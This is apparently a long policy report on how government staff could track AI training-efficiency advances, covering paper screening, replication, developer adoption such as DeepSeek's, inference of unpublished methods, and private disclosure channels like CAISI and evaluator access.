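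The amount of compute used varies enormously. The experiments behind the original transformer took about 4 x 10^19 FLOP on a single machine with eight chips, while the experiments behind multi-token prediction, which trains a model to predict several upcoming words at once, took almost 10,000 times as much. Nine of the 36 innovations needed a negligible number of FLOP, mostly because they were more efficient ways of doing the same calculation and could be validated without training a whole model. A limit of eight H100 chips, or of the compute used to train GPT-2, would have ruled out only about half of the innovations.

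A university group or a small company could therefore have originated many of these advances. Only seven of the 36 came from academic researchers, but they include AdamW, which became the standard optimiser, and FlashAttention. Staff who read only company papers would have missed both. However, fewer groups may be able to originate such advances in future. Excluding experiments that used negligible compute, the compute used grew by about 2.5x a year, while chip performance for a given price improved by 1.3x a year. If the trend holds until 2028, the median innovation will take 10^24 FLOP and about 1,000 H100 chips. These figures understate the compute inventors used, because they leave out failed experiments and later tests at scale. Barnett also had to exclude closed models, whose developers may work quite differently.

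### Discarding most of it

Suppose 10,000 papers a year claim to reduce training compute and 20 of them matter for a threshold. (Both numbers are invented.) A filter that catches 90 per cent of the important papers will pass 18 of them. If it also wrongly passes 1 per cent of the other 9,980, that adds about 100 false leads. The filter has judged 99 per cent of the papers correctly, but only 15 per cent of the 118 it passes are important. To raise that share to half, staff would have to cut the error rate on unimportant papers to about 0.18 per cent, and a filter that strict would probably reject more of the important ones.

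Adding a second, different test works better than making the first one stricter. The last row of the table shows the result if staff repeat the experiment in each of the 118 papers, and if this test keeps 90 per cent of the important methods and 5 per cent of the rest.

| Stage | Important methods left | Others left | Share that are important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All papers claiming a gain | 20 | 9,980 | 0.2% |
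| After reading | 18 | 100 | 15% |
| After repeating the experiment | 16 | 5 | 76% |

By the end, staff have missed four of the 20 important methods and have no easy way to notice. Two of the four are among the 9,882 papers rejected at the first stage, so a random check of 500 of those papers would have only about a 10 per cent chance of including either one. It would be more practical to wait until a developer reveals a method in a model report, then look up whether staff had seen the paper and why they rejected it.

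Language models could do much of the reading, and researchers already use them for similar work. METR used the coding agent Claude Code to help classify the contest records. Gundlach had Claude sort the same contest's innovations into categories for *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress*, spot-checked the results and found them fair, but called the process inherently subjective. Spot-checking catches wrong labels but doesn't measure how many important papers a model would miss among thousands, which is the error rate a scanning unit most needs to know.

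Staff could test a filter by running it over old papers and counting how many of Barnett's 36 innovations it passes. A language model would score too well on this test, because its training data probably include years of later text about which of those methods succeeded. A fair test would need papers published after the model's training data ended, and staff would have to wait to learn which of them mattered.

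The evidence is stronger for AI agents that run experiments. Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026) describes two coding agents that worked for two weeks on a version of the contest in which entrants may change only the optimiser and a few related settings. The agents made about 10,000 runs, and the better one reached the target loss in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. In a later comparison by Prime Intellect, the human record was 2,600 steps, and the best of the AI models tested, Fable 5, took 2,726. These are the company's own figures, and the task gives a clear score after every run, which an agent judging a paper's importance does not have.

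A unit would mostly want agents to reproduce a known result from a description. *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark* tests this ability with 19 tasks from the speedrun. In each task, the agent gets the previous record's code and sometimes a hint about the next improvement, which can be anything from pseudocode to a paper-like description. Staff could use the same design to test their own tools before trusting them with a new paper.

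### Extracting the claim

For each paper that passes screening, staff would fill in as much of the record as they can. They would often need a figure other than the headline one. In 2025, for example, Google DeepMind announced that its AI system AlphaEvolve had sped up one operation in the training of its Gemini models by 23 per cent, and that this had cut Gemini's training time by 1 per cent.

Poor tuning of the old method can account for an entire claimed gain. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, examined optimisers that, according to most of their inventors, train models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW. Many of those inventors had compared their optimiser with AdamW under settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen and colleagues trained a 100-million-parameter model up to twice as fast with AdamW by changing only one of those settings,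 the learning rate, which controls how far the parameters move at each step.

Wen and colleagues also found that the ranking of two optimisers can reverse late in a run, so staff should check that a paper compares finished runs. They mainly measured how much text each optimiser needed to reach a given loss. This overstates the compute saved by the fastest optimisers, which do extra calculation at every step. Good programming can keep this overhead under 10 per cent. If it were the full 10 per cent, a gain of 1.4x in text would be about 1.27x in compute, and a gain of 1.1x would disappear.

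### Repeating the experiment at more than one size

Published gains often vanish when someone else tests them. In 2021, Narang and colleagues tried more than 40 changes to the transformer on a model of about 220 million parameters, and roughly five gave a meaningful improvement. In *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1–3B*, Zhao, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested 19 newer changes (they count 20 by including the unmodified baseline). They trained models of 1.2 billion parameters on the same text with the same settings, and compared their average scores on 12 standard tests. They also trained the baseline three times from different random starting points to see how much scores vary by chance.

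Only two changes passed a strict statistical test. Training with one of them, HybridNorm, then broke down in all three attempts at 3 billion parameters. The test had to be strict because 19 separate tests, each with a 5 per cent chance of a false positive, have a 62 per cent chance of producing at least one.

A unit that kept only the two winners would probably have discarded useful methods. Zhao and colleagues retrained seven of the more promising changes at 3 billion parameters, and all seven beat the baseline. The best of them had ranked seventh in the smaller test, with a gain too small to distinguish from chance. These were single runs, so the new order is uncertain too, but it seems a small experiment can show whether a change helps without showing which helps most. Testing every method with the same settings also disadvantages those that need different ones.

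Their results give staff a reason to test capabilities as well as loss. One change, sigmoid attention, ended with a loss only 2.4 per cent above the baseline's but scored 16 percentage points lower on the tests. Small differences in loss can also correspond to large differences in compute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales* that if loss falls with compute to the power of 0.05, a 2 per cent change in loss corresponds to about a 40 per cent change in compute.

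Even careful teams can disagree about how a gain changes with scale. The table compares three tests of Muon against AdamW. The first is a study by Liu and colleagues, whose result Qiu and colleagues cite.

| Test | Model size, in parameters | Muon's speedup over AdamW |
|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues | 400 million to 1.5 billion | 2x throughout |
| Wen and colleagues | 100 million to 1.2 billion | about 1.4x, falling to 1.1x |
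| Qiu and colleagues | 190 million to 1.4 billion | about 1.4x throughout |

Qiu and colleagues think the conflict arises mainly from how researchers choose settings for larger models, which are too expensive to tune thoroughly. The speedup held when they scaled the learning rate and one other setting by rules they had worked out for each optimiser, but it quickly vanished when the scaling was incorrect. A fourth comparison, *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025), tested models of up to 720 million parameters and ranked two other optimisers above Muon. Wen and colleagues attribute most of that difference to the amount of text processed at each step, which was much smaller in the other team's most thoroughly tuned experiments.

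Results from at least two model sizes are therefore needed, and even these can mislead if staff tune the smaller model well and the larger one badly. If the decline that Wen and colleagues measured in Muon's advantage continued at larger sizes, the advantage would disappear at about 3 billion parameters, but developers have since used Muon to train models with a trillion.

Replication on this scale is not especially expensive. Zhao and colleagues used eight chips for about 16 hours for each smaller run, and 16 chips for about three days for each larger one. One smaller run for each of the 118 leads in the invented example would therefore take about 15,000 chip-hours, and one larger run for each of the 21 survivors another 24,000. At $3.44 an hour, a 2024 rental price for an H100, the total is about $135,000, or some $400,000 if staff run everything three times. The harder problem is that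 these runs use far less compute than training the models that rules cover. Training a model with 1.2 billion parameters on 23 billion tokens (short pieces of text) takes about 1.7 x 10^20 FLOP, roughly 600,000 times less than a threshold of 10^26.

### Watching for adoption

Staff can't afford to test a method at frontier scale, but a developer that uses the method in its next large model has in effect done so. DeepSeek, a Chinese company that publishes detailed reports on its open-weight models, is a good case for checking how much staff could have learned in advance by scanning research. Barnett's catalogue lists 17 innovations for DeepSeek-V3, whose technical report came out on 27 December 2024. Sixteen were already public, half of them for more than two years. The table lists the seven most recent that concern the model's design or training, leaving out a training format for filling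 gaps in text.

| Innovation | Public since | Months before the V3 report | Originator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training with 8-bit numbers (FP8-LM) | October 2023 | 14 | US company |
| Pipeline schedule with less idle time | November 2023 | 13 | Singapore company |
| DeepSeekMoE, a mixture-of-experts design | January 2024 | 11 | DeepSeek |
| Multi-token prediction | April 2024 | 8 | Company researchers in the US and France |
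| Multi-head latent attention, which saves memory | May 2024 | 8 | DeepSeek |
| Load balancing without an extra loss term | August 2024 | 4 | DeepSeek |
| DeepSeek's own version of multi-token prediction | December 2024 | 0 | DeepSeek |

By the autumn of 2024, staff could have predicted much of V3's design. DeepSeek had already used its mixture-of-experts design and latent attention in V2, released that May, and companies usually build on their earlier designs. Staff could have told officials that a Chinese developer was combining several methods that reduce the cost of training. They could have added that the papers behind three of the methods in the table (the two from V2 and the original multi-token prediction) each reported experiments totalling more than 10^23 FLOP. They could not have given the combined gain, because the gains from different methods overlap, and they could not have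 known how much compute DeepSeek would use.

Scanning is harder than the figure of 16 out of 17 suggests. Barnett worked backwards from a finished model to the papers its developer cited, while staff would have to pick out the same papers from thousands of others without knowing which ones the developer would use. The list would also omit any innovation that DeepSeek used but didn't describe.

*DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report for the next major version, shows a similar mixture. DeepSeek kept the mixture-of-experts design and multi-token prediction, and added two methods that were already public. One was Muon, which two other Chinese developers, Moonshot AI and Zhipu AI, had used in Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5. The other was a constrained form of hyper-connections, which give information several parallel paths between a network's layers. V4 also introduced two attention designs, although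 one builds on a method from V3.2. Staff could also have been misled by Engram, a memory module that DeepSeek and Peking University published in January 2026 but that is not among the upgrades listed for V4.

The most striking efficiency figure in the V4 report is that, with a million tokens of context, the larger V4 model needs 27 per cent of the compute per token that V3.2 does. This has little bearing on a training threshold because it measures the compute used to run the model. The report credits Muon with faster and more stable training, but its summary of the changes does not give a compute-equivalent gain for V4 as a whole.

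Hyper-connections also show why staff should not rely on replication alone. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, they did significantly worse than the baseline at 1.2 billion parameters and broke down at 3 billion. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their simplified version lacked part of the original design and that the method might work in much larger models. They also write that DeepSeek had used hyper-connections in V3, but in the V4 report DeepSeek presents them as a replacement for V3's conventional connections. To establish whether a developer has adopted a method, staff should use the developer's own report rather than another paper's account.

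### Recording how sure staff are

Adoption is good evidence that a method helps, but little evidence of how much, since a developer may choose a method because it makes training more stable or saves memory. Staff would therefore do better to give one confidence level for whether a method helps and another for the size of its gain. The example ratings below show how they might do this with the evidence so far.

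| Method | Main evidence | Confidence that it helps large models | Confidence in the size of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | Several large models use it; tests near 1 billion parameters range from 1.1x to 2x | High | Low |
| Constrained hyper-connections | DeepSeek-V4 uses them; a simplified version of the original form failed at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters | Moderate | No usable figure |
| Softpick, a change to attention | Better test scores at 1.2 and 3 billion parameters | Low | No usable figure |
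| HybridNorm | Better test scores at 1.2 billion parameters; failed at 3 billion | Very low | No usable figure |

Softpick has no usable figure because Zhao and colleagues compared scores at equal compute, which does not give a compute-equivalent gain. Each entry also needs a date and a note on what would change the rating, such as a second large developer adopting the method or dropping it.

### Whether public discoveries are speeding up

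Now that AI systems do some of the research, officials would want to know whether advances are arriving faster, which individual entries won't show. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (August 2026) plots public records of discovery over time and looks for a change of slope around January 2026. Seven of the plotted series track improvements in algorithms.

| Series | What it tracks | Recent movement |
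|---|---|---|
| NanoGPT speedrun | Time to train a small language model | Regular progress since September 2025; five contributions credited to AI |
| CIFAR-10 speedrun | Time to train an image classifier to 94 per cent accuracy | An AI system cut the record of 2.59 seconds by about 23 per cent |
| Hutter Prize | Compression of a fixed sample of Wikipedia | No new record since October 2023 |
| Gurobi | Speed of a commercial optimisation program on fixed hardware | Yearly gains of 13, 8.6, 13.1 and 0.6 per cent from 2022 to 2025 |
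| MIPLIB | Best known solutions to a public set of optimisation problems | Largest waves in late 2019 and early 2020 |
| Stockfish | Strength of a chess program on fixed hardware | About 50 rating points a year, with no acceleration |
| Matrix multiplication | Proven limit on how fast the work grows with the size of the matrices | Six very small improvements since 2010 |

METR found no clear acceleration in any of them. In software security, by contrast, the OpenSSL project disclosed 6 vulnerabilities in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. METR thinks there has probably been some acceleration in mathematics but finds it hard to measure.

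This is weak evidence about efficiency advances. Only the two speedruns involve training neural networks, and both use small models. AI agents collected and analysed the data, and METR warns that mistakes probably remain. But the method suits a scanning unit well, because a series with fixed rules avoids the bias of announcements. METR (2026) noted in July that reports of AI-made optimisations favour successes and are hard to generalise from. Staff could keep similar series for larger models and treat a clear rise in a series' slope as a reason to review thresholds early.

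A flat slope would be much harder to interpret. METR was somewhat puzzled by the result, given how many successes researchers had reported, and suggested several explanations. People may have spent far more on AI searches for vulnerabilities than for better algorithms, or AI systems may be better at finding vulnerabilities. AI developers may also be discovering more efficient algorithms at an increasing rate and not disclosing them.

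## What published research does not show

Staff who scan public sources can miss an efficiency advance in four ways. Its developer may never publish it, may publish it late, or may describe the method without revealing how much compute it saves in a large training run. The advance may also come from people whose work nobody follows. Each of these gaps distorts estimates of algorithmic progress differently.

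| Gap | Example | Effect on the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Never published | Papers that Google DeepMind reportedly blocked | Too low until someone rediscovers the method or a new model reveals it |
| Published late | Papers reportedly held back for up to six months | Out of date by the length of the delay |
| Value at large scale unknown | Muon in DeepSeek-V4 | A range too wide to be of much use |
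| Nobody watching | Classified government work | No entry at all |

The faster AI efficiency improves, the further a publication delay puts outsiders behind. If every advance became public six months late, the best methods would be 1.7 times as efficient as the best ones outsiders knew about if efficiency improved 3x a year, and 4 times as efficient if it improved 16x a year.

A published method can leave almost as much doubt about efficiency gains as a hidden one. Tests of Muon on models of around a billion parameters gave gains from 1.1x to 2x. If three independent methods each had that range, their combined gain could be anywhere from 1.3x to 8x. A developer that has run all three in a large model knows the actual combined gain. It also knows which other published methods failed at that size, and such failures are seldom published.

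Nobody can measure the last gap directly, but it could exist, because most of the world's AI compute probably goes to something other than frontier AI, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute*. Much of that compute no doubt goes to ordinary commercial use. Smaller projects leave fewer traces, and Epoch AI warns that its counts will miss more models as a threshold falls further behind the frontier. Small groups can still matter, because eight H100 chips would have been enough for about half of the innovations in Barnett's catalogue.

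State programmes are even harder to follow. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that a research engineer who resigned from Google DeepMind cited a classified AI deal with the Pentagon, which was announced in April 2026. The deal is evidence that some government work on AI happens out of public view, but not that any government has found a cheaper way to train models.

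### How leading laboratories changed what they publish

Google tightened its rules in at least two steps. Early in 2023 it decided to release AI papers only after it had a chance to use the findings in its own products, according to a Washington Post report described in FOX Business' *Google, OpenAI to restrict public AI research releases as competition heats up*. Staff in a scanning unit hope to read about a method and then watch for its adoption, but under this rule a product can use the method before the paper is released.

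The second step became public in April 2025, when the Financial Times cited seven current and former DeepMind scientists on stricter vetting and extra bureaucracy, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind's new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that managers sometimes held papers for up to six months and refused to release others that contained sensitive information about Google's Gemini models or comparisons that put Gemini in a bad light. Xataka On's *A Google Innovation Was Crucial for the GPT Models* quotes a current researcher who could not imagine the company releasing the transformer paper today. All three articles draw on the same Financial Times report and its mostly unnamed sources, so staff should count them as one piece of evidence.

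Developers also disclose less about the models they do release. Stanford HAI's *Research and Development*, a chapter of the 2026 AI Index, reports that training code, parameter counts, dataset sizes and training duration are no longer public for several of the most resource-intensive systems, including some from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Outsiders usually estimate training compute either by multiplying the number of parameters by the number of tokens and by six, or from the chips used and the length of the run. The first method fails without the dataset size, and the second fails without the training duration. Energy use would allow a rougher estimate, but Stanford University (2025) found that 10 of the 13 companies it scored disclosed none of the key information on environmental impact, including energy use.

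The reasons are partly commercial. The DeepMind scientists said the new rules were meant to protect the company's competitive edge, and withholding unflattering comparisons also protects its reputation. Trade secrets also complicate talks about outside evaluation. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (October 2026) cites two people familiar with the discussions who said Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Anthropic replied that this did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it redacts confidential information but does not seek approval over full reports.

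Developers also withhold research for safety and security reasons. In 2023, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever called the company's earlier openness "wrong", because he expected AI to become so powerful that sharing it freely would make no sense. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, ask how developers could secure their algorithmic secrets and how governments could help. They want to prevent catastrophe, and secrecy helps with that because an unpublished advance weakens a compute threshold only for those who have it, at least until it leaks or someone else finds it.

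Anita Schjøll Abildgaard, who runs the Norwegian company Iris.ai, argued against DeepMind's publication restrictions, saying that researchers across industries would lose access to important work. She doubted that DeepMind would now release something like AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, as readily. Her objection is about scientific progress in general. A scanning unit faces a narrower trade-off, since less publication slows the spread of efficiency advances but makes the remaining spread harder to see.

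### Developers that still disclose

Some developers do disclose useful details. DeepSeek's reports name the methods in its models, and staff could have found almost all of those in V3 beforehand. Epoch AI rates its compute estimate for Doubao-pro, a model from the Chinese company ByteDance, as high-precision because it had a parameter count and a dataset size. OpenAI says little about its training runs but has disclosed the total power capacity of its data centres, which Epoch converted into the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips. This gives only a loose upper limit on the compute OpenAI could have used for a training run, since the same chips also serve customers and run experiments.

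A developer that releases a model's parameters may still disclose little about how it built the model. Stanford describes DeepSeek and Meta as "quite opaque" even though both have released major open-weight models. Anyone can inspect the parameters of such a model, but they can't learn from them how many failed runs came before it or what text its developer collected and threw away.

### Progress inside a developer

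A company can use a new model for its own work long before selling it, a practice called internal deployment. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) argue that this could speed up AI research without outsiders noticing. Most of them work at Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deceptive behaviour. They reason that the most capable systems exist first inside the companies that build them. AI researchers are scarce and expensive, so a company has a strong motive to give their work to such a system. If being first is valuable enough, it also has a motive to keep the system from competitors. Because better algorithms need no new data centres, outsiders would not see the construction and chip purchases that have so far alerted them to rapid progress.

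Stix and colleagues give an example in which an internal system raises algorithmic progress from 3x a year to 9x. They call this a tripling of the rate. The yearly factor does triple, but the pace of research only doubles, because 9 is 3 squared and what used to be a year's progress now takes half a year. Research at three times the old pace would give 3^3, or 27x a year. Staff who kept assuming 3x while a developer achieved 9x would underestimate the efficiency of its methods by a factor of 3 after one year and 9 after two.

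There is little public evidence that developers use models internally for long periods before release, as Stix and colleagues acknowledge. OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. It finished Voice Engine, a speech system, in late 2022 and made it public in early 2024. An Anthropic employee told a journalist that the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. These cases show that outsiders can learn of a model half a year or more after it is built. None shows that the unreleased model made research faster, and OpenAI used at least some of the delay with Voice Engine for safety work.

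A sustained acceleration in AI progress would probably become visible once a developer released the resulting models. Ho, Denain and colleagues found that their capability scale can detect a rapid acceleration. But the scale needs test scores, so it would show the change only after release, and never for a model the developer kept internal.

By 2026, developers were publishing figures on how much of their own research AI does. All of the following are self-reported. Anthropic reported in *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) that its model Claude wrote over 80 per cent of the company's merged code in May. In September it reported that Claude "leads" 26 per cent of its AI research and development under human supervision, up from under 1 per cent in February, and noted that its own models had made the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that it had an "automated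 research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Help Net Security reported that people still had to intervene in more than half of the system's successful tasks of four to eight hours. Outside checks are rare, although METR has reviewed Anthropic's evidence.

None of these figures measures the rate of algorithmic progress. If 26 per cent of the work, measured in time, now took no time and the rest went no faster, the whole would finish 1.35 times as fast, and progress of 3x a year would become 3^1.35, or about 4.4x. The true effect could be smaller, because researchers also wait for compute to run their experiments, or larger if Claude speeds up the work that people still lead. A share of code written is even less informative, because the amount of code can grow without any improvement in training methods.

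### Inferring an unpublished advance

Outsiders can still look for traces of hidden methods in the models themselves. They compare how much less compute a new model needed with how much less the published advances would lead them to expect:

unexplained gain = measured reduction in compute / combined gain from published advances

In a hypothetical example, the efficiency gains published in a year multiply to 4x. At the end of that year, a developer releases a model that matches the previous best with 12x less compute. That leaves a 3x gain (12 ÷ 4) unexplained. One or more unpublished advances could account for it, but so could many other things.

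| Rival explanation | How it could produce the missing 3x | What staff could check |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong compute figures | The old model used less than outsiders think, or the new one more | Number of chips, length of the run, power supply |
| Published gains grow with scale | The same methods are worth 12x in a large run | Tests at several sizes |
| Distillation | The count leaves out the compute for a teacher model | The developer's earlier models and its statements about them |
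| Better data | The developer collected, bought or labelled text that others lack | The old method trained on the best open text |
| More compute per answer | The new model reasons at greater length | Scores at equal compute per answer |
| Tuning to the tests | Scores rise more than general ability | New tests that the developer has not seen |
| A wasteful old model | The comparison was inefficient for its time | Several older models instead of one |

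These explanations can combine, and three errors of 1.44x each would account for the whole 3x. Other errors can make the unexplained part look too small. If the published methods overlap and together give only a 2.5x gain, the unexplained part rises to 4.8x. A developer may also use a hidden advance to train a small model that takes little compute to run on far more data than necessary, so that its training compute looks ordinary. An unexplained gain of 1x therefore does not prove that the developer has no hidden advance.

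A large unexplained gain can be real without involving a secret algorithm. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a forum comment drafted mostly by an AI model and revised by its human author, gives the example of DeepMind's Gopher. Gopher matched the Cerebras-GPT and Pythia models on HellaSwag, a test of common sense, with roughly 10x less compute, and the commenter found no method in the Gopher paper that obviously explained the gap. The training data may well explain it, since DeepMind assembled its own text while the other two teams used a public collection. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it relies on one score on one test.

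Distillation is especially hard to judge from outside. Epoch AI's *Frontier language models have become much smaller* gave it as a likely reason that GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were so capable for their apparent size. Amodei later said that Anthropic had not used a larger or more expensive model in any way to train Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though outsiders have only his statement as evidence. If he is right, a careful outside analyst was wrong about that model, and more of its efficiency came from methods or data that Anthropic had not described.

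### GPT-5 and Grok 4

The best-known case for this method comes from the summer of 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 and OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month later. Epoch AI estimates that Grok 4 took about 5 x 10^26 FLOP to train and that GPT-5 took about 5x less, which implies about 10^26 FLOP. A small error in these estimates could determine whether a rule with a limit of 10^26 FLOP would cover GPT-5.

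GPT-5 and Grok 4 performed similarly. Ho, Denain and colleagues score GPT-5 at 2.65 in its high-effort setting and Grok 4 at 2.51, a gap of about three months of progress on a scale where the frontier rises by about 0.55 a year. With their average value of 0.168 for k, which measures the benefit from more compute, GPT-5's lead of 0.14 is equivalent to using exp(0.14/0.168), or 2.3x, as much training compute. Multiplying this by the 5x saving in training compute gives GPT-5 a total advantage of about 12x. The other values of k from their LLaMA comparisons give 10x to 20x.

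Published advances explain very little of this because the releases were only a month apart, and a month of progress at 3x to 16x a year amounts to 1.1x to 1.3x. About 4x remains unexplained, even without counting GPT-5's higher score, which at first sight is strong evidence of unpublished advances at OpenAI.

The compute estimates are the weakest part of the calculation. Epoch AI based its Grok 4 figures largely on public statements from xAI, which Epoch calls "often vague". Its estimate for another closed model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, indicates how large the errors could be. Epoch derived a range of 1.1 x 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP, about a factor of 3 either side of its central estimate, from Anthropic's comment that the model cost a few tens of millions of dollars. If the figures for Grok 4 and GPT-5 were each uncertain by a factor of 3, and the errors were independent, the ratio between them could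 be anything from about 1x, which would leave no compute gap to explain, to 24x.

Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* attributes GPT-5's low compute to the post-training techniques behind reasoning models, an explanation that requires no secret method. In its example, a model with $20 million of pre-training and $2 million of the new post-training performs as well as one with $200 million of pre-training. This accounts for the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-4.5, OpenAI's earlier and larger model, but accounts less well for the gap with Grok 4, which is also a reasoning model.

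But xAI says it ran the reasoning stage of Grok 4's training at the scale of pre-training. If half of Grok 4's compute went into that stage and added little, the ratio of the rest to GPT-5's compute would be nearer 2.5x. The gap would also shrink if OpenAI distilled GPT-5 from GPT-4.5. Epoch thinks GPT-4.5 took more compute than GPT-5, so the two together would have taken more than 2 x 10^26 FLOP, and Grok 4 less than 2.5 times their total. OpenAI has not disclosed enough for outsiders to tell whether it used GPT-4.5 this way.

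Grok 4 is also a weak comparison. A gap between two closed models shows only how OpenAI differs from xAI, and xAI may have used its compute badly. A scanning unit wants to know how far OpenAI is ahead of published methods, so a better comparison would be an open-weight model with a detailed technical report, trained on as much compute as possible. On present evidence, OpenAI may well have had unpublished advances in 2025, but the 5x figure can't establish their size. Staff can still use the figure to ask the company a specific question.

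### How long an advantage lasts

Officials will want to know how soon others could match a developer's unpublished advance. The delay between closed models and open-weight models of similar ability gives a rough indication. In October 2025, Epoch estimated that this delay averaged about three months, using a later version of the scale that Ho, Denain and colleagues built. Leading developers therefore seem to keep an advantage in capability for months rather than years.

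The three-month delay between closed and open-weight models does not show how long secrets last, because a developer can match a capability without learning the method behind it. It can train on the closed model's answers, find a different method, or use more compute. Suppose a closed developer has a secret method that cuts the compute it needs to a third, and an open-weight developer reaches the same score three months later by using three times the compute. The measured delay is three months, but the open-weight developer still hasn't learned the method. It would need about a year to close the gap through better methods alone if its efficiency improved by 3x a year, or about five months at 16x a year.

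The dates are also misleading because Epoch measures the delay from a closed model's release, which leaves out any months the model spent in internal use. Open-weight developers may tune their models more heavily to public tests, which would make the models look closer to closed ones than they are. A delay can also arise without any secret methods, if open-weight developers know every method their rivals use but are waiting for enough chips.

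## The channels through which developers tell governments things in private

Until a new model reveals an unpublished advance, officials will usually learn of it only from the developer or from someone the developer has given access. None of the channels through which developers privately inform governments and outside evaluators was designed to track efficiency advances. By late 2026, developers were sharing a good deal through these channels, but nearly all of it concerned what models can do and how they misbehave. Among the European and American laws on frontier models, only the EU AI Act requires developers to document how they train a model and to provide that documentation on request.

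### Voluntary testing in the United States and the United Kingdom

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, directed the US Commerce Department to require reports from companies training, or planning to train, models using more than 10^26 operations. Companies had to describe their training activities, the security around them, who held the models' parameters and the models' safety test results. The department proposed a rule requiring quarterly reports in September 2024, but President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the rule was final. The required information did not include training methods, although officials could have asked follow-up questions about an unusually efficient run.

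The federal government now relies on voluntary agreements with developers. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department, tests models before and after release. OpenAI and Anthropic have had agreements with it since 2024, and in May 2026 CAISI announced others with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. According to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models*, every major US frontier developer was then taking part. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, and developers often supplied models with safeguards reduced or removed.

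Testers can learn a lot about a model's abilities without learning how the developer trained it. CAISI's announcement mentions information-sharing and a clear understanding of "the state of international AI competition". That leaves room for a developer to discuss its training methods voluntarily, but the announcement doesn't list them as a subject.

The AI Security Institute (AISI), CAISI's British counterpart, has had close contact with at least one developer, OpenAI. The company's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes its agreements with both institutes as voluntary. AISI tested OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse, and TMCnet's *OpenAI Deepens Security Partnerships with US CAISI and UK AISI* reports that the company gave it prototypes, altered versions of models and internal policy documents. The two met weekly, and AISI filed more than a dozen reports of weaknesses.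 A scanning unit might need to talk to developers about as often, so it is encouraging that OpenAI has kept up this schedule. But these meetings were about safeguards, and a company has more to lose by discussing its training methods than its safeguards.

CAISI has become a less stable partner. According to the Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, White House officials had it take down the May announcement while they completed an executive order on AI, then told it to stop publishing its assessments in June 2026, after the order was signed. By November it had a new name, CAISSI, and no permanent leader, and officials had asked its staff to report informally to a White House office, according to AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety*. A developer worried about leaks may not mind the halt in publication, but the turnover is a bigger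 problem, because a company that gives officials a training method will want to know who will be in charge next year.

### Early access under the June 2026 order

Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), set up a second voluntary channel. A developer can ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other trusted partners, under terms on confidentiality, nondisclosure and intellectual property. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models count, using a classified test of hacking ability. The order does not authorise any mandatory licence.

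On 4 August, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that the White House had finalised the framework. The government had still not published it in September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026), so outsiders cannot check whether the government uses it to ask developers for more than access to a model. Sean Cairncross, the official who had implemented the order, lost his post in November (Hindustan Times, *White House Replaces Cybersecurity Official After Tech Outages*).

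The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the NSA both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The paper recommends using federally funded research centres as independent assessors, because they already have secure facilities and do not depend on developers for funding. A scanning unit could use the same centres to repeat experiments that involve confidential methods.

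The order sorts models by tested ability rather than training compute, so efficiency advances do not weaken it as they weaken a compute threshold. It would still cover a model that learned to hack with a tenth of the usual compute, provided the developer took part. For the same reason, officials running the scheme do not need to ask how a developer trained its model.

### Outside evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

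In September 2026, Amodei promised to let independent evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" to his company. Both companies then signed a voluntary White House accord with Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia. The signatories pledged to work with an independent auditor or evaluator on their safety practices, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). By November, the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance.

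Anthropic had done much of what it promised by December. On 15 October it announced that six METR employees had company hardware, office space and access to internal systems roughly equal to that of its own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes about risks, incidents and company practices. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) reports that Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories set in advance, and that METR may say publicly whether it thinks they were justified. Customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture are off limits.

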